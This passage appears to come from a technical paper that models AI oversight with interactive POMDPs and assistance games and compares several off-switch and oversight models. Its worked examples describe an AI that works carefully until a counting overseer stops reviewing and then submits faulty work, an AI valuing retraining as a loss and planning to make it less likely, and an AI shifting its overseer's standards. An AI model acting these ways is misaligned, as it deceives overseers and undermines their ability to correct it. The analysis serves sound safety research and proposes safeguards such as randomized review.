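### Reading and retraining the AI

An overseer can read an AI's internal records and retrain it, neither of which one agent in an I-POMDP can do to another. Reading the records breaks the non-observability assumption, and retraining breaks the non-manipulability assumption.

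Suppose a monitoring program reads the AI's reasoning and flags 70% of quick submissions and 5% of careful ones, and the overseer reviews only what the program flags. An AI that has always worked carefully will have seen a review rate of 5%. If it assumes this rate is fixed, it values quick work at 2.85, although quick work is worth 0.9. In a stochastic Bayesian game, the two players act at the same time, and a type's probabilities depend only on what happened in earlier rounds. No type can represent the overseer correctly, because her decision depends on what the AI is doing in the current round.

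Retraining is a bigger problem for the model because it changes the AI's own preferences and way of reasoning. An interactive state contains nothing about either, because the AI takes both as given.

A designer can relax both assumptions by treating the AI the way Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi treat lights that an agent can switch off, as part of the physical state. This means replacing $S$ with

$$S^{+} = S \times V \times L,$$

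where $V$ is a set of possible versions of the AI and $L$ is the set of possible contents of its readable records. Reading the AI is then an ordinary observation of the physical state, and retraining it is an ordinary change from one version to another. The models of the AI that she considers must also match the version in the state.

This makes the model much larger. A thousand physical states, 20 versions and 50 kinds of record give a million states. The number of nested models also grows. With ten models at each of two levels, the AI has on the order of 100 planning problems to solve, but if every model of the AI comes in 20 versions, it has about 2,000. Someone also has to estimate the probability that a given round of training turns one version into another, which is far harder than estimating how often a person reviews.

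The enlarged model could also give the AI a reason to avoid being retrained, because a planner values future rounds by its present payoffs. Suppose the AI now earns 3 per round from quick work that the overseer accepts, and a retrained version would always work carefully and earn 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present version would count being retrained as a loss of about 10. If some action made retraining less likely, the AI could include that action in its plan. A designer can avoid this by leaving retraining out of the model, but then the AI can't predict one of the most important things the overseer might do.

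### What other models assume she knows

Other formal models start from what the overseer wants and knows. In an *assistance game*, the AI tries to maximise the human's payoff without knowing exactly what it is. An early form, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats her preferences as a hidden type that the AI infers from her behaviour.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only she knows which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she approves the action only when it is good, waiting is worth 6. If she makes the right decision with probability $c$, waiting is worth $10c - 4$, so the robot should wait only if $c$ is above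 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

If the robot's list of types contains only fixed approval rates, the robot treats the overseer's answer as unrelated to whether the action is good. With an approval rate of 60%, waiting is worth only $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, so the robot acts without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never gains by waiting if it models the human as a random part of the environment. A type can therefore predict the overseer's approval rate perfectly and still remove the robot's reason to ask her.

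In this game she knows everything that matters about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that condition. In one of its examples, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only she knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

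| Her system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the overseer does best to approve only when her system is new, and the expected payoff is 1. If the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. So an assistant that wants exactly what she wants can do better by sometimes bypassing her, even though she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also show that giving her more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant ask less often.

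In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study repeated decisions where, in each state, the AI either acts or asks and the human either trusts it or oversees it. She can intervene only if it asks. Overman and Bayati prove that if the AI gains by acting instead of asking in some state, the human doesn't lose by it. The proof requires that a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy, and that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, which makes the guarantee almost automatic.

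In a test based on 144 tool-use tasks, two language models learned to coordinate when to ask and when to oversee. One model played the human, so the test is evidence that two programs can learn their roles together, but not that a person would adapt the same way. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work.

Tong's game adds information that only the AI has. In the main example, a warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which its supervisor can't see. Taking an item from the shelf is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the supervisor puts the chance of an unsound shelf at 0.3. The action is therefore worth 49 on average, so she lets the robot go ahead if she ignores the fact that it asked her. If she knows that it asks only when something is wrong, she stops it.

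These two overseer types have the same preferences and the same beliefs about shelves, and differ only in what they think a question from the robot means. In Tong's example, asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that its supervisor would want to stop a dangerous action at all. If the robot could be facing either type, asking is worthwhile when the probability that the supervisor takes the question as a warning is above $100/(0.5 \times 840)$, or about 24%. Tong concludes that designers should make such questions credible, for example by keeping them rare enough to be informative.

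A person can also be wrong about what the AI has done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré describe behaviour by a list of features. $\lambda$ holds the features that are present, $\epsilon$ the features the person believes are present, and $R$ how much she values each. Her rating is $\epsilon \cdot R$, but the behaviour is actually worth $\lambda \cdot R$ to her.

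Suppose the features are "ball grasped" and "hand near ball". The overseer believes both are present and rates the behaviour 5, but the hand is only near the ball. If she cares only about grasping, the behaviour is worth 0 to her, and if she cares only about nearness, it is worth 5. Her rating is consistent with either preference because she believes both features are present. If she then sees clearly that the hand is near the ball without holding it, and rates this 0, the AI can conclude that she values grasping. Lang and Forré prove that ratings reveal her values completely if her beliefs about the videos cover enough different combinations of features. The AI also has to know what she believes when she sees each video, though Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models might supply a good enough approximation.

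At the other extreme, each agent knows the other's whole policy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds on *program equilibrium*, in which programs read each other's source code before they act. A program called FairBot cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that each can find this proof, even though needing proofs about each other seems circular. Both therefore cooperate without any hierarchy of strategy levels.

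Lin and colleagues replace the proofs with a language model that reads the opponent's code and writes a program in response. Their method requires policies written as readable code, because one agent can't interpret another's neural network weights this way. A human overseer has no source code. The closest thing is her written procedure, which rarely covers everything she does.

| Model | What the human knows about the AI | What the AI doesn't know about her |
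|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The action it proposes, and what that action is worth to her | What the action is worth to her |
| Garber and colleagues | Its policy in optimal play, but not what it has observed | What she has observed |
| Overman and Bayati | The state it is in and its rewards | Her policy, until it learns from practice |
| Tong | How likely each kind of private information is | What she values |
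| Lang and Forré | What she thinks she saw it do | What she values |
| Lin and colleagues | Its complete source code | Nothing |

None of these models includes a human who is uncertain about the AI's aims. In each one, the AI shares her aims by assumption, or she knows its rewards or its code, or the model omits her view of its aims. The sceptical overseer doesn't fit any of them, although a 2% suspicion is enough to make her behave differently from the counting overseer.

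### Influence over the overseer

Suppose all five premises hold and the AI has an exact model of the counting overseer. Quick work always contains a fault, and she never hears about faults in work she has accepted. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the AI's best plan is to work carefully six times and quickly from then on, which is worth 25.3, compared with 20 for working carefully throughout. From the seventh submission onwards she loses 10 every time but still puts the error rate at 1/11. Her estimate is badly wrong because the AI predicted everything she did and planned around that estimate.

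Representing the overseer accurately therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI is safe, and it can make the AI more dangerous if its payoffs differ from hers. The non-manipulability assumption doesn't exclude this plan, since the AI influences her only through work that she really reviews. Shared aims help but may not be enough. Garber and colleagues cite earlier results showing that an AI in an assistance game can have reason to interfere with what the human observes, and that training on human ratings can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

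An AI may also influence what she wants. Suppose that after a year of working with it, she minds a missed fault half as much, so her loss from one falls from 10 to 5. Accepting work with a 15% error rate used to mean an average loss of 1.5 per submission, more than the loss from a review. The average loss is now 0.75, so she accepts the work. If the AI aims to satisfy whatever standards she has at the time, it gains from this change and has a reason to encourage it. If it always keeps to her original standards, it has no such reason, but it will also ignore her if she decides on reflection that she was too strict. Researchers who study influenceable preferences have not agreed on how to choose between her earlier and later standards.

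One proposal is to compare her views with those she would have formed without the AI's influence, and to penalise the AI for the difference. Those views can't be observed, so estimating them needs another model of her. Another proposal is to stop the AI from planning through her reactions, but that wouldn't protect the counting overseer. An AI that considers only the current round also works carefully while she reviews and quickly once she stops, so it produces the same outcome without planning to.

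A third possibility is to use an interactive POMDP, in which the AI's rewards can depend on the overseer's beliefs. A designer could subtract a penalty proportional to the gap between the overseer's estimate of the AI's error rate and the true rate. In the example, the gap is 10/11 once the AI switches to quick work, and the switch gains it 1 point per round, so a penalty of more than 1.1 times the gap would remove the gain. The penalty works only as well as the AI can estimate the overseer's belief and its own error rate.

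The overseer can also choose a rule that is safe for the AI to know. Suppose she reviews 40% of submissions, chosen at random after the AI has finished its work. Quick work is then worth 1.8 to the AI and careful work 2, however well it can predict her. A selective AI can't tell which submissions she will check, so the reviewed work is representative of the rest, which answers the sceptical overseer's doubt. The rule is also close to the simplest type a list could contain. Reviewing lowers her payoff by an average of 0.4 per submission for as long as they work together. By the counting overseer's estimate, every review after the sixth clean one loses more than it saves, so she is more likely to keep checking if she follows a written procedure than if she decides day to day.
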